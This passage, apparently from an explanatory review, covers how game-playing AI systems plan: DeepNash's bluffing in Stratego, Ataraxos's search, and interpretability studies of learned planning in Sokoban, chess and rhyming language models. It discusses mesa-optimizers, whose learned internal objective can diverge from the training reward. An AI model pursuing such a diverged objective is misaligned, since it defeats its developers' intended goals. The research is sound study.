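Here, r is the original reward, a is the player's action, π is the player's policy, and π_ref is the player's reference policy. The symbols b, μ and μ_ref are the opponent's action, policy and reference policy, and λ sets the strength of the change to the reward. A player's reward falls when the player chooses an action more often than the reference policy would, and rises when the opponent does the same. With λ at 0.2, choosing an action twice as often as in the reference lowers the player's reward by 0.2 × log 2, or about 0.14. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes the effect as discouraging new actions from straying too far from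 the policy at the start of the round.

In the next step, both players train on the changed reward until their policies stop moving. The charge for straying damps the circling, so the policies settle at a fixed point where

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Q(a) is the average original reward for action a against the opponent's current policy, and ∝ means that the results are scaled so the probabilities add up to 1. This fixed point is usually not an equilibrium of the original game, because the reference policy still affects it. So in the last step, the fixed point becomes the new reference policy, and training starts again from there.

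In matching pennies, with rewards of +1 and −1, λ at 0.2, and two players who both start out showing heads 80% of the time, the rule gives these policies:

| Reference policy | First player shows heads | Second player shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% |
| After one round | 58% | 45% |
| After two rounds | 49% | 48% |
| After three rounds | 50% | 50% |

Stratego is far too large for such exact calculation, so DeepNash stores its policy in a neural network that learns from sampled games and can only approximate each fixed point. Perolat and colleagues write that DeepNash's style of play converges to a Nash equilibrium, but the theory guarantees convergence for the exact rule, and DeepNash's record against people suggests that the trained network was still some distance from equilibrium.

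### DeepNash's results and its bluffs

DeepNash won more than 97% of its games against the best earlier Stratego programs, and it won every game against several of them. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 games against human players on Gravon, an online Stratego site, and reached third place or better in the site's all-time ranking.

Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, think the Gravon result overstates DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left the site by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won. The sample is small, but a policy close to equilibrium should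 have roughly matched those players.

DeepNash plays in ways that human players recognize as cunning. In one game that Perolat and colleagues describe, it chased an enemy Colonel with a Scout, as if the Scout were a much stronger piece. The human opponent concluded that the pursuer was probably the Marshal and tried to lure it into an ambush by the Spy, the only piece that can beat the Marshal by attacking it. DeepNash eliminated the Spy while risking only the Scout.

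In another game, DeepNash gave up a Major and a Colonel early on and by doing so learned where the opponent's Marshal, General and several other strong pieces were. It was well behind in material, but its network estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and it won. The planner in the Flag example would never make this kind of sacrifice, because it places no value on gaining information.

DeepNash has no component designed to predict what the opponent will think, and training is enough to explain the Scout's pursuit. The best policy in the chasing game above includes some bluffing, and a learning rule that raises the probability of moves that lead to wins can reach roughly the right amount without representing the opponent's beliefs. A trained policy can therefore produce play that looks deceptive and far-sighted without decision-time search, although the network might still do something like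 planning internally.

### A newer agent without search

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for Generals.io, a faster game with hidden information. Players expand across a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells and try to capture the enemy's base, called the general. They can see only their own cells and adjacent ones. Both players move at the same time, every half-second, so there is little time to search. A public scoreboard shows how much land and how many troops each player has.

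The agent has about 15 million parameters and trained for seven days on four GPUs. Its only reward signal was whether it won or lost. Training directly on the full game failed at first because an untrained agent almost never finds the enemy general by accident. Straka and colleagues therefore started with the two generals a few cells apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved.

The agent then played on the game's public ladder for two months, running on an ordinary laptop. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the player the community considers the best ever by 189 games to 67, and another top player by 32 to 18.

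It also won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, the strongest program written by hand. Each turn, Human.exe goes through about thirty kinds of plan in a fixed order and carries out the first that applies. It also keeps an explicit record of where hidden armies might be. In this case, a well-trained policy beat explicit planning and explicit beliefs, though a better planner might have done better.

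The network seems to have learned something like its own belief about where the enemy general is. Straka and colleagues examined one of its attention heads, the small components that determine which parts of the input the network draws on. After the two sides had met, but before the agent had seen the enemy general, this head focused on the block of nine cells containing the general on 32% of turns, and on that block or a neighbouring one on 79%. Random guesses would score 1.6% and 12%. When the enemy didn't attack, the focus sometimes moved away from nearby locations, from which an attack would already have arrived. Straka and colleagues point out that these measurements don't establish whether the head affects the agent's moves.

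### How Ataraxos searches

Ataraxos also starts from a policy trained by self-play, with a learning rule related to DeepNash's. The rule penalizes departures from a very random policy and limits the size of each update. The penalty and the updates both start large and shrink during training. One network learns to arrange the pieces and another, the move network, learns to move them and to estimate who will win.

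Sokota and colleagues then trained a belief network on games that the finished program played against itself. These games record the true identity of every piece, so the network can learn to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player has observed. It predicts them one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. For example, if it has already placed the Marshal on one square, it won't place a second Marshal elsewhere.

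To choose a move, Ataraxos goes through these steps:

1. The belief network generates a set of possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. The number is about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves, so a position with 25 legal moves gets about 40 arrangements.
2. The program tries every legal move in every arrangement and plays each game forward. The candidate move comes first, and the move network then plays both sides for another 39 moves.
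3. The move network estimates the value of each final position, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and the program averages these estimates for each candidate.
4. The program adjusts the move network's probabilities in favour of candidates with high averages and picks a move at random from the adjusted policy.

The adjustment follows this formula:

π_new ∝ [π_old × ρ^(αη) × exp(ηQ)]^(1/(1 + αη))

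Here, π_old is the move network's policy and Q is the average from step 3. The policy ρ, called the magnet, picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves. The step size η sets how strongly the estimates change the policy, and α sets how strongly the magnet pulls the policy towards randomness. Sokota and colleagues write the formula with β in place of 1/η.

Suppose there are two moves, and the move network and the magnet both give each move a probability of 50%. The rollouts give the first move a value of 0.6 and the second a value of 0.2. With η at 5 and α at 0.2, αη is 1, so the exponent outside the brackets is 1/2. The ratio of the first move's new probability to the second's is exp(5 × 0.4)^(1/2) = e, or about 2.7 to 1, which gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the move network had instead given the first move 20% and the second 80%, the same magnet and rollout values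 would give the first move a new probability of 58%.

Ataraxos uses much less damping than this. Its settings are equivalent to a step size of 50 and an α of 0.002. So if two moves start out equally likely and one has an estimated value 0.05 higher, the probability of that move rises to about 91%.

The rollouts avoid the mistake in the Flag example. After the first move, the move network picks each side's moves using only what that side could have observed. If the candidate move is to wait, the network must then attack without information about where the Flag is, and it will hit the Bomb in about half of the rollouts. Waiting therefore scores about 0.5, and the safe move scores higher. The limit on each adjustment addresses the bluffing problem by stopping a small advantage for one move from making a mixed policy predictable.

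Ataraxos's search is consequentialist planning, with a world model that combines the exact rules, the belief network's estimates of the hidden pieces and the move network's predictions of how both sides will play. It improves only the current move, whereas AlphaZero's tree search also improves choices at many later points. Every later move in an Ataraxos rollout comes from the unimproved policy, so the search can miss a plan that depends on several unusual moves in a row. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that extra computation can improve play only up to a limit, because the search amounts to one more step of training.

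The predictions also rest on the assumption that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. The belief network learned from Ataraxos's own games, so it may wrongly predict the pieces of a person who arranges them differently. To reduce this problem, the researchers switched off random parts of the network during training, a standard way to help a network handle unfamiliar cases.

### The match against Pim Niemeijer

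Ataraxos's main test was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a Dutch player with four world championships and more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. The match took place in July 2025, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, and *Nature* published the research in October 2026.

Niemeijer had some advantages that DeepNash's opponents on Gravon lacked. He knew he was facing a program that would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for wins and draws. Even so, 20 games against one person could fail to expose a weakness like KataGo's vulnerability to the ring attack. Ataraxos later played 40 games against people attending the 2025 World Championship and won 38.

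During the match, the agent ran 1,000 rollouts for each move, each 40 plies (single-player moves) deep. This took about 1.26 seconds per move on a single high-end graphics processor, which is faster than people play. Players who studied its games said that it used some common bluffs less often than humans do, but used others that humans consider too risky. They also found that its movements revealed little about the identity of its pieces.

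### How much the search added

Sokota and colleagues measured the effect of search by changing one part of the search at a time while keeping the trained move network the same.

| Version | Seconds per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone, no search | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| Search used in the match: 40 plies, 1,000 rollouts | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| 10 plies, 1,000 rollouts | 0.46 | 2,189 |
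| 40 plies, 200 rollouts | 0.50 | 2,189 |
| 10 plies, 200 rollouts | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| Match search without the magnet | 1.26 | 2,174 |
| Match search with a simpler belief model | 1.07 | 2,148 |
| Match search with no penalty for leaving the move network's policy | 1.26 | 1,733 |

Search added 123 rating points, so by the usual formula the full program would score about 67% against its own network. The smallest search tested provided 74 of those points in about a fifth of the time. Search added far more to AlphaGo Zero's network, 2,130 points, but the two gains aren't directly comparable because Stratego involves more chance, which Sokota and colleagues warn can compress rating differences.

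The simpler belief model assumes that the opponent arranges and moves pieces at random. It still uses hard evidence, such as the fact that a piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb, but ignores how people tend to play. The program lost 70 points with this model, more than half the benefit of searching. The margins of error for the two versions overlap slightly, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

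The last row shows the program without the penalty for leaving the move network's policy. It almost always plays the move with the highest estimate, because a lead of only 0.01 multiplies a move's odds by about 150. This made it 362 points weaker than the network without search. Sokota and colleagues attribute the loss to the search overfitting to quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share. This is model exploitation, which also affects learned simulators, but here the rules are exact and the errors are in the predictions of how the opponent will play and what the opponent's hidden pieces are.

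Search also improved play in other games. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, adding search raised the share of perfect games from 70% to 78% with two players and from 27% to 58% with five. In the Chinese card game dou dizhu, the program with search beat its own network playing without it. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, which uses a different search method and was the first program to surpass the best human players at Fog of War chess, in which each player sees only part of the board.

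### What separates the two Stratego programs

Ataraxos has the better record against top players, but it differs from DeepNash in much more than its search.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Search when choosing a move | No | Yes |
| Separate belief model | No | Yes |
| Practice games | About 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
| Estimated training cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
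| World Championship demonstrations | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

The cost estimates come from Sokota and colleagues and use 2025 rental prices. The DeepNash estimate relies partly on a researcher's memory that training took two to three months. Even if that estimate is far from correct, the gap is so large that Ataraxos must have learned far more efficiently. Its learning rule, networks and game simulator all differ from DeepNash's, and any of them could have made its policy stronger even without search.

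The two programs have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. Results against other programs can't show which is stronger, because both win nearly all their games against the older ones.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison against a person is a pair of 50-game matches in Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side. The belief network wasn't ready when testing began, so Niemeijer first played the policy network without search, which won 26 games, lost 21 and drew three. He then played the version with search, which won 31, lost 14 and drew five, even though he had by then had plenty of practice against a very similar style of play. Counting draws as half, the program's score rose from 55% to 67%. Search also improved results in the rating tests, but a difference this size between 50-game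 matches could be chance. For the full game, Sokota and colleagues report no match between Niemeijer and the network alone, so it is unclear how many of the program's 15 wins depended on search.

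## Planning that networks learn to do internally

Ataraxos searches because its designers wrote a search procedure and attached it to a trained network. DeepNash has no such procedure, but its network could still do some planning in its activations, the numbers it computes between its input and output. This is hard to check because the network would have learned any such planning in training, so there is no written procedure to read. Researchers have looked for internal planning mainly in networks that solve box-pushing puzzles, play chess or write rhymes.

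### Learned optimizers

Training searches for weights that make a network score well, and the resulting network may or may not perform a search itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a learned system that is itself an optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through a set of possibilities, such as actions or plans, for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system.

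A network could look ahead without meeting this definition. Suppose the delivery robot's network has learned to drive well. If the network works out one route to the customer's door and follows it, it looks ahead but doesn't compare alternatives. If it works out several routes and takes the one that does best on some internal measure of a good trip, it is a mesa-optimizer. The internal measure may differ from the reward used in training. A robot rewarded for punctual deliveries might have learned to prefer short routes, which usually get it there on time but not when they are jammed with traffic.

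*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, under which an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The agent can make those predictions in any way, without a separate world model, but a plan it never evaluates doesn't count.

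### What would count as evidence

Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues point out in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that nobody can observe planning directly. In one well-known experiment, a participant makes a first choice that usually leads to one situation but occasionally to another, then a second choice that may earn money. When a win follows the rarer situation, someone with a model of the task can take that rarity into account, while someone who simply repeats rewarded choices cannot. The experiment seemed to distinguish planning from habit until other researchers argued that more sophisticated model-free learning could produce the same choices.

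To look for a plan inside a neural network, researchers often train a probe, a small program that uses the network's activations to predict some fact, such as which way a robot will turn five streets from now. The probe may succeed because the activations contain the plan, or because the probe has learned to work out the plan itself. To distinguish these cases, researchers train a second probe on the raw input or on the activations of a network with random weights, and measure how much worse it does.

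A probe can read information from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers also alter the activations. If they change the activations to encode a different route and the robot then drives that route, those activations help determine what the robot does.

A network that builds a plan bit by bit should do better if it can run for longer before it has to act, while a lookup table would give the same answer however long it ran. Improvement with extra thinking time therefore also suggests planning. This evidence is less direct than evidence from an intervention, because more computation could also help a network judge the current position.

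### A Sokoban agent that benefits from waiting

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained an agent to play Sokoban by trial and error, without a world model. Its network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each action. Each layer stores its activations in a grid that lines up with the squares of the board.

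Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone, looking for an agent that could handle unfamiliar levels, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. They asked whether a definition based on an agent's inner workings should exclude a network that copies a planner almost perfectly. Several of the networks they compared with the DRC had a structure that imitates a planning algorithm.

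| Network | Structure imitates planning | Levels solved after 20 million steps | Levels solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | No | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a standard image network) | No | 14% | 96% |
| Simple convolutional network | No | 25% | 92% |
| I2A (simulated rollouts) | Yes | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC (search tree) | Yes | 1% | 57% |
| VIN (repeated value calculation) | Yes | 12% | 56% |

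The networks with a planning structure did worst after a billion steps. No network had seen the test levels before, so memorizing solutions could not explain the scores. But a simple convolutional network with no memory or repeated computation solved 92% of the levels, so the solve rate is a poor test of whether a network plans.

The effect of thinking time is stronger evidence of planning. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that showing the DRC its first view of a level ten times before it moves raises its solve rate by 4.7%. The trained agent also often pauses for a few steps before acting. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the benefit of extra time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because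 the agent had learned to solve those without extra time.

### Reading and rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan inside a DRC agent. They guessed that the network might store, for each square, whether and in which direction a box will leave it, and whether and from which direction the agent will step onto it. For both, they labelled each square up, down, left, right or never, based on what the agent later did, and trained probes to predict the labels.

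The simplest probes received only the 32 activations for one square. Each had 160 parameters, too few to compute much of a plan, and they did far better than probes that received the raw board. Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, and the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for its first five steps, the predictions grew more accurate as it waited.

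To test whether the agent uses these stored plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal. The agent normally takes the short one. The researchers added the pattern for the label "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long route. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added patterns of similar size taken from randomly initialized probes.

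| Layer altered | Agent's own route, probe pattern | Agent's own route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes worked too, perhaps because a large enough disturbance can block the short route by accident, but the probes' patterns worked much more often. Each type of test used 200 levels, made from 25 designs in eight orientations, so the levels were less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

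Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read a copy's plans, the more extra levels that copy tended to solve when given time to think.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker and consists of examples. In one, the agent plans to push a box along an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then switches to a longer one. In another, it changes which box it plans to push to which target. Both look like evaluation, but they don't show what the network computes when it drops a plan.

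### How the plan grows

Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered a similar network and found that they could read its plan without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each holding one number for every square, and 59 of these channels record future paths. For example, a high number for a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

To check this, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. The greater number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing just 37 of them at random still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

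The weights that connect these channels build the plan in roughly four stages:

1. The network marks a few squares next to each box with directions that lead away from it, and a few squares next to each target with directions that lead towards it.
2. Each mark spreads to the neighbouring square. A path that starts at a box grows forwards, and one that starts at a target grows backwards. Other, weaker connections let a path turn a corner, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them.
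3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. When a path runs into one, the connections that extend paths carry the negative number back along it and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for another path.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the one that is slightly stronger soon takes over.

Suppose a box has to move three squares right and two down. The network extends one path rightwards from the box and another upwards from the target at the same time, and they join at the corner. It thus combines forward search with backward chaining, and does so for several boxes at once. If two boxes will cross the same square at different times, separate long-term channels store the later move until the first box has passed.

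The connections in the second stage contain part of a world model. They represent the rule that a push to the right moves a box one square right, and the negative numbers represent the rule that walls stop boxes. Nobody gave the network these rules, and it was never trained to predict the next state of the board.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last stage on a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both routes started out about equally strong, but within two steps only one was still active. When the researchers removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. In another test, they made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, and an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same main components in four more networks trained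 from different starting weights.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer and that the strength of each path serves as its learned value function. Targets produce positive numbers and obstacles produce negative ones, much as good and bad outcomes would. But this value function only loosely matches the training reward, which penalized the agent 0.1 for every step, because a path's strength doesn't reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one connects first. By exploiting this difference in timing, the researchers could make the agent take the longer route.

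Whether this meets Hubinger's definition depends on how strictly one reads it. The network searches for paths that join boxes to targets and resolves conflicts between candidate paths. But unlike the delivery robot at the fork, it does not add up the expected reward of each complete plan and compare the totals.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program built on AlphaZero's design. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network without the program's tree search. The network picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers, yet reaches a rating of over 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information it stores at each one.

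Jenner and colleagues used chess puzzles that have one winning move and a known best continuation. They kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because simple rules of thumb were less likely to solve them. In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers altered a small detail of each puzzle, such as the position of one piece, so that the original solution no longer stood out. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one, a method called activation patching. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's second move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting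 the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, patching even the most sensitive other square typically had less than a third of this effect, measured in log-odds.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. It is part of one of the network's 360 attention heads, which control how squares exchange information. They set a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the network's support for the correct move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe modelled on this head predicted where the player's next move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

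These results apply to difficult puzzles that Leela gets right, and they don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They are also weaker for puzzles in which the opponent doesn't immediately capture the piece that just moved.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the same network looks further ahead. Jenner and colleagues had tested the third move, counting both players' moves. Cruz found that the fifth and seventh also influence the first, though the seventh seems close to the limit. The attention head that carries information back from the third move often does the same for later moves, so Leela seems to use a partly general method rather than a separate one for each depth. Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect. This is odd for a network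 that looks ahead in a two-player game, though Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles are usually obvious.

Cruz also looked for signs that Leela compares one line of play with another. He used 609 positions with two good lines, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square of the follow-up move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. One would expect this if Leela chooses between the lines partly by what comes later, but Cruz cautions that his methods cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

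### When the network finds the move and plays another

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the middle layers favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on them, and found look-ahead there too. The player's next move still had an outsized influence, and probes could read it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles Leela solved.

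A sacrifice was the right move in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but Leela usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that its last layers are generally biased toward safe play. When they adjusted the activations to weaken this bias, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The bias is normally useful. The last layer raises Leela's rating by about 600 points, so its changes must help far more often than they hurt.

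These mistakes don't come from the training target. Leela's network is trained to match the results of tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. So the network would have learned the right answers if such positions had come up in training.

Like AlphaZero, Leela has a value output. Sandmann and colleagues used it to rate the positions after the winning move and after the move Leela preferred. It rated the winning move higher in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, so a program that compared just those two positions would have avoided nearly all of these mistakes. In these puzzles, the policy network looks ahead but doesn't choose the move whose future scores best by its own value estimate.

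### Strong chess without search

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a different chess network to copy the evaluations of Stockfish, the traditional chess program that AlphaZero beat. The network plays strongly with no search procedure attached, and it resembles Leela's policy network in design and strength.

Suppose Stockfish searches a position deeply and gives White a 70% chance of winning. That number summarizes the search, so a network that learns to predict it benefits from the search without looking at any future positions. The network can't memorize every position, but it can learn features that tend to go with certain evaluations, such as an exposed king or a knight that attacks two pieces at once.

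A second network might arrive at 70% by tracing the likely moves through its layers. Both networks would play well in new positions and would probably improve with more training. A hard puzzle doesn't distinguish them either, since the first network may recognize the kind of pattern that the second works out. A high rating shows that a network's evaluations are good, but gives little information about how it produces them.

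Telling them apart takes experiments like those on Leela. Because the network trained on Stockfish's evaluations is so similar to Leela, Jenner and colleagues think it may also have learned to look ahead or search internally, but they didn't test this.

The design of these networks limits how they can search. Each of AlphaZero's hundreds of simulations per move can build on the results of earlier ones, but a 15-layer network that runs once per move can do only 15 rounds of computation. It could follow several lines of play in parallel, but it cannot repeatedly revise a large search tree. The DRC benefits from waiting because it can continue its computation from one step to the next.

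### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, even though it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before the model begins the second line of a couplet, its activations already represent words that could end the line, and changing those activations changes the line it writes.

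A model could also rhyme without planning, by writing most of the second line freely and checking the first line's last word only when it needs a rhyme. Later studies have tried to find out which models plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which an early choice of rhyme affects the final word, from backward planning, in which the choice also affects the words before the rhyme. With backward planning, a model that has chosen to end on "sea" might mention a ship or a sailor in the middle of the line.

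The study tested Qwen-3, a family of models of different sizes. Without intervention, the 14-billion-parameter version rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When the researchers altered the features that represent the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The researchers then removed the last word from the altered second lines and had the models complete them without the alteration. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the middle of the line had done little to prepare for the new rhyme. That figure is somewhat inflated because the test included only couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly, but it suggests that their backward planning is weak at best.

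Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, probes could read the coming rhyme at the break between the lines, and did so more accurately in larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched the activations at the line break, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhymes much. In that model, control of the rhyme moves from the first line's last word to the line break at around layer 30, and five attention heads account for about 90% of the transfer. The other models continued to rely on the first line's last word, and the information at the line break had little effect on their rhymes.

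This may not contradict the Qwen-3 result. Features at the end of the first line can include those on the rhyming word itself, which Ma and Rui agree is influential. *What's the plan?* (2026) also found that models differ in which positions they use. It reports signs of planning in even the smallest models it tested, though the signs were weaker there. The circuits it found for rhyming and for answering questions were similar but not identical. These models may therefore have several task-specific ways of preparing for a later word instead of one general planner.

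### Following a line and comparing futures

A consequentialist planner has to represent its next few steps, compare alternatives, and choose between them by an objective. A network can do the first without the other two, and the experiments provide evidence for different parts of this process.

| Experiment | Future steps guide the choice | Compares alternatives | Chooses by an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
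| Sokoban: solve rates and thinking time | Suggested by behaviour | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sokoban: reading and rewriting plans | Yes | A few examples | Not shown |
| Sokoban: tracing the connections | Yes | Yes, between competing paths | Partly |
| Leela: the next move | Yes, along one line | Not tested | Not tested |
| Leela: later moves and second lines | Yes, up to the seventh move | Some evidence, for two lines | Not tested |
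| Leela: forgotten puzzles | Yes, but other preferences override it | Not tested | No, in these puzzles |
| Chess network trained on Stockfish | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Language models: rhymes | Yes, in some models | Not tested | Not tested |

The Sokoban agent comes closest to this kind of planning, since its paths compete and the winning path determines what it does. Sokoban suits such planning unusually well, because a plan is a path across a grid and the network's memory has the shape of that grid. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a standard image network that plays Sokoban and in a DRC that plays a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

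A direct test for an internal objective would be to change it and see whether the plans change to match. This is simple in principle with AlphaZero, where reversing the sign of every score would make the same search look for ways to lose. The studies of Sokoban and Leela altered routes, moves and a general preference for safety, but they did not give a network a new goal and test whether it worked out new plans. In the Sokoban agent, it isn't clear what a researcher would change to make it prefer long routes, because its preference for short ones comes from how fast paths grow.

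## Do capable agents need a world model and planning?

Experiments have found planning inside some trained networks, but they don't show that a network had to plan to play well. Some researchers argue on more general grounds that a sufficiently capable agent must pursue outcomes, contain a world model or search for plans. An argument for one of these conclusions may not support the others.

### Obstacles that nobody can foresee

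Barnett and Gillen's argument is about AI systems that could carry out scientific work on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Barnett and Gillen reason roughly as follows:

1. People can specify such a task only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps. Nobody can write a recipe for curing cancer, but people can describe success, for example as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.
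2. The work will run into many different obstacles, and nobody can predict them all. A team building a fusion rocket might find that its steel is faulty and have to renegotiate with the supplier or find another.
3. The agent can't work out every solution in advance. There are too many possible obstacles, and stored solutions may not help with an entirely new kind.
4. The agent must therefore work out solutions as it meets the obstacles.
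5. The successful solutions have little in common except that they lead to the desired outcome, so the agent needs some way to recognise actions that lead there.

They conclude that the behaviour of such an agent will look like the pursuit of outcomes.

The third step is partly about time. Suppose there are a million possible obstacles, each takes a minute to solve, and the agent will meet a hundred of them. Solving them all in advance would take almost two years, while solving only those that come up would take less than two hours.

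But training can also produce general rules that cover situations nobody listed, so an agent need not either store every solution or work each one out from scratch. A simple network with no memory solved 92% of Sokoban levels it had never seen, and the Generals.io agent beat the best human players without searching. Both games have fixed rules, and new positions have much in common with old ones. In January 2024, Barnett and Gillen observed that language models such as GPT-4 often stopped behaving like consequentialists when they met novel obstacles. The third step depends on how far learned rules generalize, which only experiments can settle.

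A project could also need planning without any single AI doing all of it. People could choose between plans and leave the rest of the work to AI. Barnett and Gillen calculate that an AI making research 30 times faster would be doing about 97% of the work. People could still choose between plans as part of the remaining 3%, but they would have to do so much faster than they do now.

### From working out a solution to comparing futures

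An agent can find a new solution without predicting and comparing futures, for example by following a fixed procedure. A robot that keeps its left side against the wall will find its way out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall. It takes a different route in each maze without comparing possible routes.

Another way is trial and error. Someone with a bunch of unlabelled keys can try each one until the door opens. They have to recognise success, but only after it has happened.

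Neither method is well suited to large scientific projects. The wall-following robot relies on a feature that all its mazes share, and a new kind of obstacle may lack any such feature. Trial and error works best when each failure wastes little and can be undone. A chemist with 10,000 candidate compounds who can test one a day might need 27 years to find the right one. If a model can correctly narrow the candidates to 100, the search takes at most 100 days. This large gain in efficiency is a strong reason to expect agents that do such work to use prediction, but it doesn't show that other methods can't succeed.

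Barnett and Gillen's conclusion is only about behaviour, and an agent could behave that way without comparing alternatives as the delivery robot does at the fork.

### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an observer can use its choices to work out how its environment responds to actions. The theorem limits an idea that the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991, that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action without any internal representation of the world.

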